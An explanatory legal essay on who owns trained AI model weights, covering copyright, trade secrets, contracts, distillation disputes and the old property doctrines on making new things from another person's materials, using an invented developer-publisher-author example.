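# Who owns a trained AI model, and what that means for control, shutdown and liability

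## What is a trained model, and what would it mean to own one?

A trained AI model is a computer file full of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model responds to whatever a user types or uploads. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. A large model draws on the work of many people, including the writers of its training text, the workers who graded its early answers and the company that paid for the computing. Who owns the result is a question for property law, which has had rules since Roman times for things that one person makes from another's materials, such as wine from a neighbour's grapes. It is also a commercial dispute, because many of the writers never agreed to contribute. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright.

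People use the word "own" loosely in disputes over AI models. Title is legally recognised ownership, enforceable against everyone, not only the other party to a contract. Control is the practical power to run, change, restrict or stop a model. Liability is legal responsibility for the harm it causes. One person usually has all three for a bicycle, but they are often split between different parties for a model.

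### From text to weights

Training starts with more or less random weights. For a language model, the training program shows the model part of a text and has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each possible token. Lemley and Cooper use the phrase "The dog barked at the", after which a trained model might give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon".

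The program then measures the error. Say the passage really does continue with "cat", and the model gave "cat" a probability of 10%. The usual measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability: −ln(0.10), or about 2.3. At 50% the loss would have been about 0.7. Calculus then supplies, for every weight in the model, the rate at which the loss would change if that one weight changed slightly. This rate is the gradient, and the program uses it to move each weight a short step in the direction that reduces the loss:

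new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.2, a weight of 0.5000 becomes 0.4998. The program repeats this with the next text until it has worked through the dataset or the budget runs out.

Nothing in this procedure puts an author's work in a particular place. One page of a novel shifts nearly every weight by a hair, and each weight ends up as the outcome of shifts from nearly every page in the dataset. Developers also process text in large batches and average the errors before each step, so a crowd of authors shares every adjustment. And the size of a step depends on where all the earlier steps left the weights, which means that the same page would have had a different effect a week earlier. (Researchers do have methods for estimating how much particular data changed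 a model, but they are approximate.)

Someone can point to the exact 1s and 0s that hold an ordinary text file. Lemley and Cooper write that this is generally impossible for the material a model has retained, and that even the people who build models typically don't know what that material is or where it is stored. A model can also be much smaller than its training data. Lemley and Cooper quote a 2022 remark by Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, that the company had compressed two billion images, totaling 100 terabytes, into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, compared with about 50,000 in the originals.

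An average can hide large differences between works, though. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, the opening "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and picked the most probable next token every time. The model continued with the text of the first Harry Potter book, and their research has extracted what amounts to a verbatim copy of it. This is called memorisation, which happens when training leaves a model able to reproduce a passage. Lemley and Cooper warn against generalising about it, even for a single model, because the model may have memorised one book and kept almost nothing specific from another. A single ownership rule for all training data would have to cover both cases.

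### Who contributes

A contributor, broadly, is anyone whose data, labour, money or earlier model went into making the model. Authors and publishers, whose texts are used in training, are the obvious examples. Data subjects, the people those texts describe, contribute personal facts, and they complain more often about privacy than about copying. Labellers write sample answers and rank the model's replies. Engineers design the model and run the training, on chips that a cloud company may own. Labellers, engineers and cloud companies normally work under contracts that leave the result with whoever pays, which is why most of the litigation comes from authors.

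Users and the makers of earlier models contribute too. The makers of Vicuna, a chatbot model, started from Meta's LLaMA and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on conversations that users had shared on a site called ShareGPT. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) cites Vicuna to illustrate the tension between reuse and claims to own a model. Meta had trained LLaMA on other people's writing, and the shared conversations contained replies from OpenAI's ChatGPT, which was also trained on a mass of writing. A claim to own Vicuna could be based on any of these contributions.

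In an invented case, developer D spends $160 million on computing and staff. Publisher P licenses an archive worth $30 million to D. D also takes works worth $10 million at licence prices from authors S without their consent. The finished model is worth $1 billion.

The inputs cost $200 million, of which D supplied 80%, P 15% and S 5%. The model is worth $800 million more than its inputs, and most of the dispute is over that $800 million. The percentages measure what the inputs cost, not how much worse the model would be without S's books. It might be much worse or hardly worse at all.

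### What an owner has

Crouch (2026), in *Property Rights Based on Possession, Including Intellectual Property, and General Intangibles*, points out that a person who builds a machine from steel and copper she bought already owns the machine. Her title to the materials carries through to the product. D cannot claim title to the model this way. It paid for chip time and salaries, but it had only a licence to use P's archive and no permission to use S's works. Its title would have to come from some other rule, and it is uncertain whether present law has one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) rates copyright in weights as unlikely because copyright requires a human author, but notes that no precedent settles the point.

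If some rule did give D title, what would D have? Lawyers and philosophers usually start from "Ownership", a 1961 essay by the Oxford jurist A. M. Honoré, which breaks full ownership down into eleven "incidents". Most are powers or protections, and a couple are burdens.

| Honoré's incident | What it would mean for model weights |
|---|---|
| Right to possess | Having the file and keeping it from others |
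| Right to use | Running the model for one's own purposes |
| Right to manage | Deciding who else may run it, and on what terms |
| Right to the income | Collecting subscription and licence fees |
| Right to the capital | Selling, altering or deleting the weights |
| Right to security | Keeping title unless one chooses to give it up |
| Transmissibility | Passing title to a buyer or successor |
| Absence of term | Holding title with no expiry date, unlike a patent |
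| Duty not to use harmfully | Not running the model in ways that injure others |
| Liability to execution | Losing the weights to creditors over an unpaid debt |
| Residuary character | Getting powers back when a licence ends |

An owner can part with several of these and still be the owner. A landlord gives up possession and use for the length of a lease but remains the owner because both come back at the end. How many an owner can give up is contested, and philosophers disagree about which entitlements are essential to property, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property*. The disagreement has practical consequences for models. If the power to exclude others is central to ownership, a developer that has published its weights for anyone to download owns very little, whatever its licence terms, but if ownership is only a bundle of rights, the developer still holds some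 of them, perhaps including a right to forbid certain commercial uses.

Possession is hard to apply to a file. Crouch explains that American commercial law substitutes control for possession when a thing is intangible, and that whoever controls the private key to a cryptocurrency possesses the cryptocurrency. For weights, the nearest equivalent is probably control over the servers that store them.

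The incidents can also be separated less deliberately. If a court awards S a 5% share of the title to D's model, D still has the file on its servers and can still run it, alter it or turn it off. Suppose a hospital, as deployer, then builds a diagnostic tool on the model and the tool harms a patient. The patient would naturally sue the hospital and perhaps D. S never handled the model and could not have stopped the tool's release. They might well want the income from their share without the duty to prevent harm, and the law would have to decide whether to allow that.

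Companies routinely separate ownership from control, since corporate law encourages owners to leave business decisions to managers. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) takes this separation further with the example of an automated newsletter, in which software gathers the articles, mails them to subscribers and collects the payments. If the record of who owned it vanished, the newsletter would keep going out. Fagan is mainly concerned that nobody would pay tax, and proposes letting a new owner take over such a system, with a bounty if needed. Liability raises the same problem, because a person harmed by ownerless software would have nobody to sue even while the program kept running.

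### Consent or payment

Suppose the law does give S a right over the use of their works. It still has to settle what happens when somebody uses the works anyway. The standard framework comes from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it and pay a price that a court or other public body sets, and the holder's protest that she would have asked for more counts for nothing. Some rights are inalienable, meaning that the law forbids their sale even between willing parties. ("Liability" here concerns the price of taking something. It is a separate matter from liability for the harm a model does.)

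Different rules can protect the same right in different situations. A property rule protects a house against a private buyer, but only a liability rule protects it when the government takes it for a road.

Calabresi and Melamed use an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres to explain why taking should be allowed at all. The tract is owned by 1,000 people in 1,000 equal parcels, and each owner values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 people of the neighbouring town would pay an average of $100 each to have a park there, or $10 million, so the park should be created. But each owner can guess that there is $2 million to spare and hold out for a share of it. If enough of them ask for more than $10,000, the total passes $10 million and there is no park. If a public body sets the price, owners gain nothing by holding out. The drawback is that some owners really do value their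 land at more than the official price, perhaps for sentimental reasons, and nobody can tell them apart from the owners who are bluffing.

D's dealings with S have the same structure, and the amount S could demand depends heavily on timing. Before training, D stands to gain $810 million from the project before paying S anything, assuming it pays P in full. If S's works are indispensable, S could use a veto to ask for most of that. If the model would be nearly as good without them, D would leave them out and the veto would be worth little. After training, D has already spent the money, so if S can stop D from using the model, D would pay up to the cost of starting again without their works, perhaps another $160 million plus the delay, even if those works had barely mattered. Under a liability rule that follows licence prices, S collect about $10 million whether before or after training.

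If S is divided among 1,000 authors, that $10 million comes to $10,000 each, and each author requires a separate negotiation. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) treats such high bargaining costs as central to copyright. By its account, the technology sector wants a blanket exemption for training, while rights holders' representatives want a compulsory licence, which is a liability rule. It opposes any single rule for all content and uses. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) similarly divides the law on personal data into permission beforehand and compensation afterwards, and puts the right to damages under Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in the second group.

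India has a detailed proposal for a liability rule. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that a government working paper of 8 December 2025 would let developers train on all lawfully accessed copyrighted works. Authors could not refuse, but developers would have to pay statutory royalties. The committee behind the paper rejected both free use, which the large technology companies favoured, and voluntary licensing, which creators favoured, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). The committee's second paper was due by February 2026 but had still not appeared in October, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

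The Delhi High Court disagreed with the working paper, but it did not favour a veto either. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held that language models would become uneconomic to develop if training required licences from many sources, and that an injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian developers and millions of users. This is close to the Guidacres argument, and it is a good argument against giving each author a veto. It does not show that authors should go unpaid. The objection about sentimental owners also still stands, because a novelist who would not have sold to D at any price gets the same royalty as one who would have been glad of the money.

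### Weights copy for almost nothing

A large difference between model weights and property law's old examples, such as wine and timber, is that a thief can copy the weights while the owner still has them. Crouch calls ideas and knowledge nonrivalrous because one person's use does not get in the way of another's, as it would with land or a vehicle. Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, but running the model takes chips and electricity, and two people can't use the same chip at full capacity at once.

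The old rules also assume that somebody's materials are gone for good, so applying them to model training takes some care. A winemaker who uses a neighbour's grapes deprives the neighbour of a harvest, but D's training run left S's books intact. S lost a licence fee and may lose sales to the model's output.

Copying also weakens several of Honoré's incidents in practice. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* observes that after a leak, the holders of a model may lose practical control over what others do with it. D could keep full legal title and still be unable to manage how the model is used. The right to destroy is weakened too, because deleting D's file doesn't affect the copies on other people's machines.

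Because a model can be copied, sharing one would also differ from sharing a physical good. Three claimants can divide a cask of wine by the litre, but a third of a file of weights would be useless to each of them. A court could instead give each a complete working copy at almost no expense. The three copies together could be worth far less than one copy held by D alone, because much of the $1 billion presumably depends on D being the only seller. If D, P and S all sold access to the same model, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it.

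## Does present law give anyone title to model weights?

A developer with title to its model could sue anyone who had a copy without permission, even someone who had never signed a contract. No major jurisdiction has a property right made for model weights, so developers have to rely on rights designed for other things, such as books or machines, and most of these fit weights badly.

### Copyright

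Copyright would suit D best, because a copyright owner can stop anyone from copying, adapting or distributing the work, even someone who never promised the owner anything. But copyright covers only original expression by a human author, and it is hard to show that weights are original expression or that a human authored them.

Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but the program sets the weights. Nobody at D decided that a particular weight should be 0.4998. A developer could reply that a photographer doesn't place each speck of colour either, and American courts have accepted photographs as works of authorship since 1884. The comparison is strained, because a photographer usually has some idea of the picture she wants, while nobody knows beforehand what a good set of weights will look like.

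Copyright also excludes functional things. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system could stop people from copying the book but not from using the system. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act now applies the same rule to systems, processes and methods of operation. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that this exclusion covers weights, since nobody can read them as expression and their function is to make the model predict. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, also conclude that weights are largely uncopyrightable, because they are in effect the "procedure" that a model follows.

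Copyright protects ordinary software even though it is functional too, but American courts first set aside whatever function or efficiency dictated and protect only what remains. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), an appeals court refused to protect a spreadsheet program's menu commands because they were the means of operating it. Source code usually has some expression left because people write it and other people read it, but it is hard to see what expression would be left in a file of weights.

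Copyright might protect text that a model has memorised. Lemley and Cooper extracted a Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, so McCabe's claim that weights do not embody expression from the training data is too strong for a model like that. The book's expression is J. K. Rowling's, so it could support an infringement suit against Meta but not Meta's own claim to the weights.

### Patents and the EU database right

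A patent is stronger than copyright in that it binds even someone who independently invents the same thing. The invention must be new and non-obvious, and the applicant must publish enough detail for a skilled reader to reproduce it. D could perhaps patent a training technique. McCabe thinks the weights themselves are poor candidates, because a model's learning builds up gradually, often through use, with no single inventive act. D would also be reluctant to publish how to make a model whose value depends on other people not having it.

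The EU has a database right that rewards investment and requires no creativity, but it probably doesn't cover model weights. Under the Database Directive of 1996, anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it for fifteen years. The directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that a user can look up individually, like the entries in a phone directory, and a single weight is meaningless outside its model. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2004, in a dispute over lists of horse races, that money spent on finding and collecting existing material counts but money spent on creating it doesn't, and training creates the weights. D's training set has a better chance of qualifying than the model does, but only if D is based in the EU.

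### Trade secrets

Trade secret law fits weights much better. US federal law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The information can be purely functional and needs no human author. McCabe leaves open whether weights qualify, but a model that D keeps on its own servers behind access controls should usually meet both conditions.

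Trade secret law protects against people who steal the secret or break a duty to keep it. It does not stop a rival from independently training an equally good model, or from buying a product and reverse engineering it.

Chinese courts have applied this law to AI development in some detail. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, a review by 吴 and 郑 (2026) for the law firm Han Kun, describes a case that China's Supreme People's Court decided on 25 December 2025. A company had spent seventeen months developing software that finds a fingertip in an image, for a product that reads aloud whatever the user points at. Its chief technology officer left and founded a competitor, and three core developers followed. Within two months of its founding, the competitor was supplying a tablet maker with the same capability. The competitor claimed to have built the software itself from open-source code.

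The court didn't believe this. A model of this kind needs a great deal of data and repeated training, so two months was implausibly fast. The products also behaved alike, and the former employees had had access to the originals. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof to the new company, which could not adequately document its development work or show a lawful source for its training data. The court held the company and the people behind it jointly liable. The secrets in that case were the training code and a database of nearly a million labelled images, so the ruling does not establish that weights are a trade secret. The same reasoning would easily apply to weights, though, and it spares a developer from having to prove theft by comparing two opaque files line by line.

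A firm can easily lose trade secret protection by making its data public, as in a dispute over Mandarin speech recordings that 吴 and 郑 also describe. A firm had collected 1,505 hours of recordings, and another company offered 200 hours of them as a free download to attract users. The trial court treated the recordings as a trade secret. The appeal court disagreed because the firm had already told the public on its website how to download them, but the firm still won under unfair competition law.

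### The Douyin ruling

A court has also ruled on weights themselves under unfair competition law. On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect that turns a user's face into a manga character in real time. Douyin had trained the model on characters that artists drew by hand and on matching real-life data. Seven weeks later Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its app B612. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, alleging that Yiruike had copied the model's structure and parameters (weights).

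The Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided the appeal on 31 March 2025. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the judges found the two models highly similar in architecture and in the data in their convolutional layers, the parts of an image model that detect visual patterns. Yiruike produced no evidence of a substantial difference. The court ruled that Douyin was protected under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not by copyright.

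*China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (China IP Law Update, 2025) gives a translated summary of the reasoning. Douyin had invested heavily in the model, which then brought it users and income, so the model's structure and parameters counted as a competitive interest that the law protects. Yiruike had used them directly, saving itself the cost of drawing training data and training a model, and had then competed for the same users with a close substitute. The court held that this violated accepted business ethics in the AI field. The Supreme People's Court later included the case in a list of typical cases, which it publishes to keep lower courts consistent.

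This argument is about labour and free riding, and it is probably close to what many people mean when they say a developer "owns" its model. But Douyin got something narrower than title, because its claim depended on Yiruike's conduct and on the rivalry between the two apps. An owner with title could also sue a student who ran the same weights at home for fun, even though the student would not obviously have competed unfairly with anyone.

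### How contracts fill the gap

McCabe, who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts, argues that AI vendors obtain by contract the exclusive control that copyright law does not give them. In his example, a bank licenses a fraud-detection model, and the vendor improves the model by fine-tuning it on the bank's transactions, fraud labels and corrections. McCabe finds five kinds of clause across the industry's standard contracts that leave the improvement with the vendor.

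| Clause | What the contract provides | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Service framing | The bank buys access to a service and receives no copy of the system | Using the model, or helping to train it, gives the bank no stake in it |
| Narrow definition of output | The bank owns what the model returns, such as a fraud score | The adjusted weights are not output |
| Reserved rights | The vendor keeps every right that the contract does not grant | Silence about the weights favours the vendor |
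| Improvement clause | Improvements belong to the vendor, whoever caused them | The bank's labels and corrections earn it no share |
| Use restrictions | The bank may not reverse engineer the model, extract it or train a competing one on its output | The bank cannot rebuild elsewhere what it helped to improve |

When the contract ends, the vendor can sell the improved model to the bank's competitors.

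McCabe wants a judge to ask first whether one of these contracts gives one side exclusive control over something that intellectual property law leaves free. If it does, the judge should ask whether the customer could see and value what it was giving up, and whether enforcing the contract would undo the policy behind section 102(b). He doesn't want courts to strike down these contracts wholesale, but on the bank's facts he thinks a court should hesitate, and might read the improvement clause narrowly or decline to enforce the use restrictions.

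One objection to McCabe's argument is that banks have lawyers to advise them on these contracts. A bank that leaves the improvements with its vendor presumably gets better service or a lower price in return, and judges who second-guess such bargains make every contract less predictable. McCabe concedes that this objection has force, but answers that the bank can't watch the weights change or measure its own contribution, and that it signs before anyone knows what the improvements will be worth. In his experience, even large customers rarely get to negotiate these terms.

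That answer is only partly convincing. Businesses often sell things of uncertain value, such as the right to drill for oil, and courts enforce the sale. Customers have also won some concessions on training. In 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer opted in. McCabe's argument is stronger against the use restrictions, which affect competitors who had no part in the negotiations. But closer scrutiny would not give the bank the model, because the weights would still be on the vendor's servers even if a court struck out the improvement clause.

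American appeals courts disagree about how far a contract may restrict what copyright leaves free. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that limited the use of an uncopyrightable database, because a contract binds only its parties and so creates no right against the world. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit had refused to uphold copyright-like control over the functional parts of a program. The *ProCD* reasoning is better for D. But if D's terms are enforceable because they bind only the people who agreed to them, they can't give D rights against everyone else, as title would.

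### Is a copy of the weights personal property?

Another approach starts from the stored copy rather than the information itself. Grimmelmann and Mulligan's *Data Property* gives the example of Kyle Goodwin, a sports videographer who kept backups of his footage on the file-sharing site MegaUpload. In January 2012 US authorities had the site's servers disconnected in a criminal copyright case, around the time Goodwin's own hard drive crashed. He owned the copyright in the videos, but that didn't help, because copyright lets an author stop others from copying and gives no right to get a file back.

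Grimmelmann and Mulligan propose that anyone who controls at least one copy of some data possesses that data, even if the copy is on another company's machine. Whoever wrongfully deletes it would be liable, just as if they had destroyed the possessor's car. This property right would not restrict what someone else could do with another copy.

American courts disagree about whether conversion, the civil wrong of taking or destroying someone else's goods, can cover purely electronic records. New York's highest court held in 2007 that it can, and the Supreme Court of Arkansas has held much the same. Courts in Tennessee and Georgia have refused to extend conversion to electronic information, and federal judges have read Texas and Wisconsin law the same way. Courts also disagree about copying. A federal court in Washington State let a conversion claim proceed although the plaintiff still had the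 records, while a North Carolina court held that there is no conversion unless the plaintiff loses access.

Grimmelmann and Mulligan's rule would help D if a cloud company wrongly wiped the disks that held the weights. D would have a property claim in addition to any rights under the hosting contract, and would not need to own the disks. The rule would help much less with copying, D's main worry. Under the North Carolina approach, an engineer who copied the weights and left D's file intact would not have converted anything.

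Britain has legislated on digital property, but the effect on weights is probably small. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things in possession, such as a gold bar, and things in action, such as a debt. Bitcoin didn't fit comfortably into either. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither category. The reform came from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Its *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* (2025) explains that the Commission wanted legislation to confirm a further category for crypto-tokens and potentially other assets.

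The Act removes one objection but doesn't by itself turn anything into property. The Ministry of Justice's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2024) acknowledge that there are arguments over whether digital files are property at all. The Law Commission's 2023 report suggests they are not. Wiggin's law firm summary, *Let's make it official*, explains that a crypto-token is rivalrous because its network prevents anyone from spending it twice, whereas a file on a hard drive is not rivalrous. English law also recognises no personal property in pure information, according to A&O Shearman's *Law Commission final report on digital assets*.

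A file of weights fails the rivalry test for the same reason. But the Act leaves the details to judges, so an English court could still adopt a theory like Grimmelmann and Mulligan's.

### Leaks, open release and distillation

Secrecy and contract protect model weights poorly once they have leaked. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced LLaMA and began sharing it with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. A developer in that position can sue the leaker, if it can find them, and probably anyone who took the file knowing it was stolen. The claim gets weaker as copies spread, because information that everybody can download is no longer secret.

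A developer that openly releases its weights gives up secrecy and must rely on its licence. Henderson and Lemley point out that such licences ordinarily depend on copyright, because copying would be unlawful without permission and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. If there is no copyright in the weights, a person who gets them from a third party needs no permission to copy them and has not agreed to any conditions.

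When Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use. They thought the makers of open image models had perfect test cases, because people were using the models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the licences almost always forbid. San Francisco's City Attorney, rather than a developer, eventually sued over such images.

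Legislators may be expecting too much of these licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make their licensees preserve a hidden label in AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the label. Revocation is effective against a customer who depends on the developer's servers, but its effect is doubtful against someone who has the weights on their own machine.

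In distillation, a company sends many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers, without copying the weights file. The new model has different weights but behaves in some of the same ways. Copyright gives the original developer little help, because AI companies generally claim no ownership of their models' output, and some assign any rights in it to the user. Trade secret law is also hard to apply, because the developer sold the answers. The developer is left with the clause in its terms of use that forbids training a competitor.

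In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to its scale and purpose here, and to the companies' unauthorised access and breach of the developers' terms of use. They call the extracted capabilities "proprietary", but breach of terms is a contract claim. Their immediate practical advice to American developers is to detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive and share intelligence with each other.

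China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). The ministry has a point about title, since it is hard to name a law under which OpenAI or Anthropic owns what its model can do. But breaking a contract is still a legal wrong. The Douyin ruling is also awkward for the ministry, because the Beijing court objected to a company saving itself the cost of training at a competitor's expense. A distiller would answer that Yiruike had used the other company's actual weights.

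### What D holds today

D has a file and a set of contracts, and it has a trade secret for as long as it keeps the weights secret. It almost certainly has no patent on the weights and probably no copyright in them. If it does business in China, it may be able to sue a competitor that copies them.

D's legal protection depends on who has the model. If an engineer takes the file to a rival, D can sue them both for misusing a trade secret, and sue the engineer for breach of contract, with a good chance of winning. If a customer distils the model, D can close the account and sue under its terms of use, provided it can identify the customer and find a court willing to enforce those terms. D may have no claim against a stranger who downloads the weights a year after a leak.

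D can still sell the model for about $1 billion. The buyer would get the file, D's promise to delete its own copies, and the contracts with staff and customers, and would have to guard the servers to keep everyone else out. P has no title to the weights either, only its fee and any conditions it wrote into the licence. S may be able to sue D for copying their books, but that claim is about the books, and winning it would not by itself make S part-owners of the model.

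## Who owns a new thing made from other people's materials?

D has a file and some contracts but no clear title to its model, and property law has older rules for someone in that position. The rules on specification, the making of a new thing from another person's materials, decide whether the maker or the owner of the materials owns the result. American courts usually treat specification as part of accession, the broader principle that the owner of the main thing also owns whatever joins it or grows from it. No court appears to have applied either doctrine to model weights. But the old disputes closely resemble D's dispute with S, because the maker had used something without valid permission and ended up with a product worth much more than the materials.

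### Wine, parchment and painted boards

Roman lawyers argued for generations about who owned wine that one man had made from another's grapes. According to Otto's lecture slides for the University of Hagen, the Sabinian school favoured the owner of the grapes and the Proculian school favoured the winemaker. The emperor Justinian adopted a compromise in the Institutes, a textbook of AD 533 that had the force of law. In Moyle's translation, *The Institutes of Justinian* (1913), ownership depends on whether the new thing can be turned back into its materials. A bronze vessel can be melted down, so it belongs to the owner of the bronze. Wine and oil cannot be turned back into grapes and olives, so they belong to whoever made them.

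A maker who supplied some of the materials has a stronger claim to the new thing. Someone who makes mead from his own wine and another person's honey owns the mead, because he contributed all of the labour and part of the material.

The reversibility test is simple but ignores value. A silversmith who turns another person's silver into a cup worth fifty times as much gets no title to the cup. A winemaker who uses another person's grapes owns the wine even if it is worth less than the grapes were. Otto quotes two later German scholars, Wolff and Raiser, who thought the criticism of this compromise was deserved. Austria still has the compromise in section 415 of its civil code.

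Justinian had separate rules for joining one person's thing to another's, and they are hard to reconcile. If a weaver works someone else's purple thread into his own cloth, the thread becomes part of the cloth even if it was worth more. If someone writes a poem on your parchment, you own the manuscript, even if the letters are gold. But if he paints a picture on your wooden board, he owns the board too, because Justinian thought it absurd to treat a painting by Apelles, a famous Greek painter, as an accessory to a worthless plank. The same could be said of a great poem on cheap parchment. Justinian's text compares writing to crops that take root in a field, but that comparison doesn't explain the different rule for painting, since paint sticks to a board at least as firmly.

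The person who loses title in these cases can usually get money. The owner of the purple thread can sue the thief for its value. You can't recover your parchment from Titius without paying him for the writing, if he came by the parchment honestly. A builder who puts another man's beams into his own house keeps them as long as the house stands, but owes double their value. According to Moyle's text, the builder was allowed to keep the beams so that buildings wouldn't have to be pulled down.

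These rules give different results for D's model. If S's books are like purple thread, D owns the model and S can sue for the value of the books, which is $10 million at licence prices. If they are like beams, S can claim $20 million, but the model stays in use. The parchment rule seems badly suited to weights, because it would give D's model to a cloud company if D had saved the file on a disk rented from that company.

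### Corn into whisky, trees into hoops

American judges borrowed the Roman examples but disagreed about what they meant. In *Silsbury & Calkins v. McCoon & Sherman* (1850), New York's highest court considered a dispute over whisky that distillers had made from corn belonging to a man named Wood. Wood's creditors seized the whisky, and the distillers sued for its value, arguing that the corn had become a new thing that belonged to them.

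Wright, an Ohio judge, traced the case's three rounds in an 1877 opinion. The first two decisions depended on whether the corn had lost its identity, and the second held that the distillers' motive did not matter. The highest court reversed, holding that if the distillers knew the corn was Wood's and that they were violating his right, the whisky was Wood's, no matter how much they had changed the corn. The trial judge had refused to hear evidence of what the distillers knew, so the court ordered a new trial.

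The court's best argument is an example about iron. Under the lower court's rule, a trespasser who digs up another man's ore and smelts it into iron would owe only the value of the ore, because iron is a new kind of thing. But if he steals iron and sells it to an honest buyer who makes it into cutlery, the original owner would keep title, because cutlery can be melted back into iron. The honest buyer would lose all his work, so the rule would treat him worse than the thief.

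In 1871, Michigan's Supreme Court heard the case of a more sympathetic maker, George Wetherbee. He had bought timber from a man named Sumner after checking a title summary that listed Sumner as a co-owner of the land, but Sumner had already sold his share. Wetherbee cut the trees and made them into hoops, and the landowners sued to get the hoops. He offered to prove that the standing timber was worth $25 and the hoops nearly $700, but the trial judge refused to hear the evidence.

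In *Wetherbee v. Green*, Cooley found the physical tests unsatisfactory. Someone might be able to trace a piece of wood into a church organ, but nobody would give the organ to the owner of the wood. Yet under some of the old authorities, a man who had only doubled the value of someone's corn by malting it could keep the malt, because it no longer looked like corn. Cooley thought the law should aim at substantial justice between the two people, and that the relative value of the materials and the labour mattered more than any chemical or mechanical change. Making Wetherbee hand over the hoops would penalize him twenty or thirty times the value of the timber for an honest mistake.

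The court ordered a new trial to decide who owned the hoops, at which Wetherbee could try to prove his good faith. If he succeeded, the judge was to tell the jury that title had passed to him and that the landowners could claim only damages. Cooley expressly left open what would happen to a deliberate taker.

Six years later, in *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin* (1877), the same judge found that labour worth nearly twice the materials was not enough to change who owned the product. Michael Hertin and his partners had mistakenly cut cordwood on a mining company's land and piled it beside a lake, and the company took it. The wood was worth $2.87½ a cord on the bank, of which labour accounted for $1.87½. A jury awarded the cutters the cost of their labour, but the Michigan Supreme Court reversed the award. Cooley compared the cutters to a mechanic who renovates the wrong empty house and then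 bills the owner. He reasoned that the company might have preferred its trees standing, and that people would have little reason to check boundaries if they were paid for their mistakes.

Cases of deliberate taking remained difficult. Wright recounts how English judges dealt with them through damages in disputes over coal. A miner who honestly strayed under a neighbour's land paid what the coal would have cost in the ground, while a dishonest one paid the full value of the dug coal, with no deduction for the cost of digging it. One of the New York judges who were overruled in the whisky case had asked what should happen to a trespasser who makes stolen ore into watch-springs and multiplies its value a thousandfold. He thought giving the springs to the owner of the ore would go far beyond fair compensation.

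### The German rule

Modern German law followed the Proculians. Under section 950 of the Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, a person who creates a new movable thing by processing materials owns it, whether or not they acted honestly, unless the processing is worth substantially less than the materials. Courts value the processing by subtracting the value of the materials from the value of the finished thing. Kirchner's *Der Eigentumserwerb nach § 950 BGB* gives a rough minimum of about 60% of the materials' value. In one of its examples, a business makes €30 of cloth into clothes worth €200, so the processing is worth €170, far more than 60% of the cloth's value.

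Section 951 then gives the person who lost the materials a claim for money, but no right to have the work undone. In 1971 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, applied these sections to two stolen bulls that the thief had sold to an unsuspecting meat factory. Buying the bulls did not make the factory their owner, because German law does not let an honest buyer acquire stolen goods in a private sale, but processing them did. The factory still owed the farmer their value of 1,701 marks. It objected that it had already paid the thief that sum, and the court told it to recover the money from the thief.

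A developer that buys data from a broker could also have to pay twice. If D had bought S's works for $10 million from a broker with no right to sell them, D would own the model under the German rule but would owe S another $10 million, and would have to try to recover the first payment from the broker.

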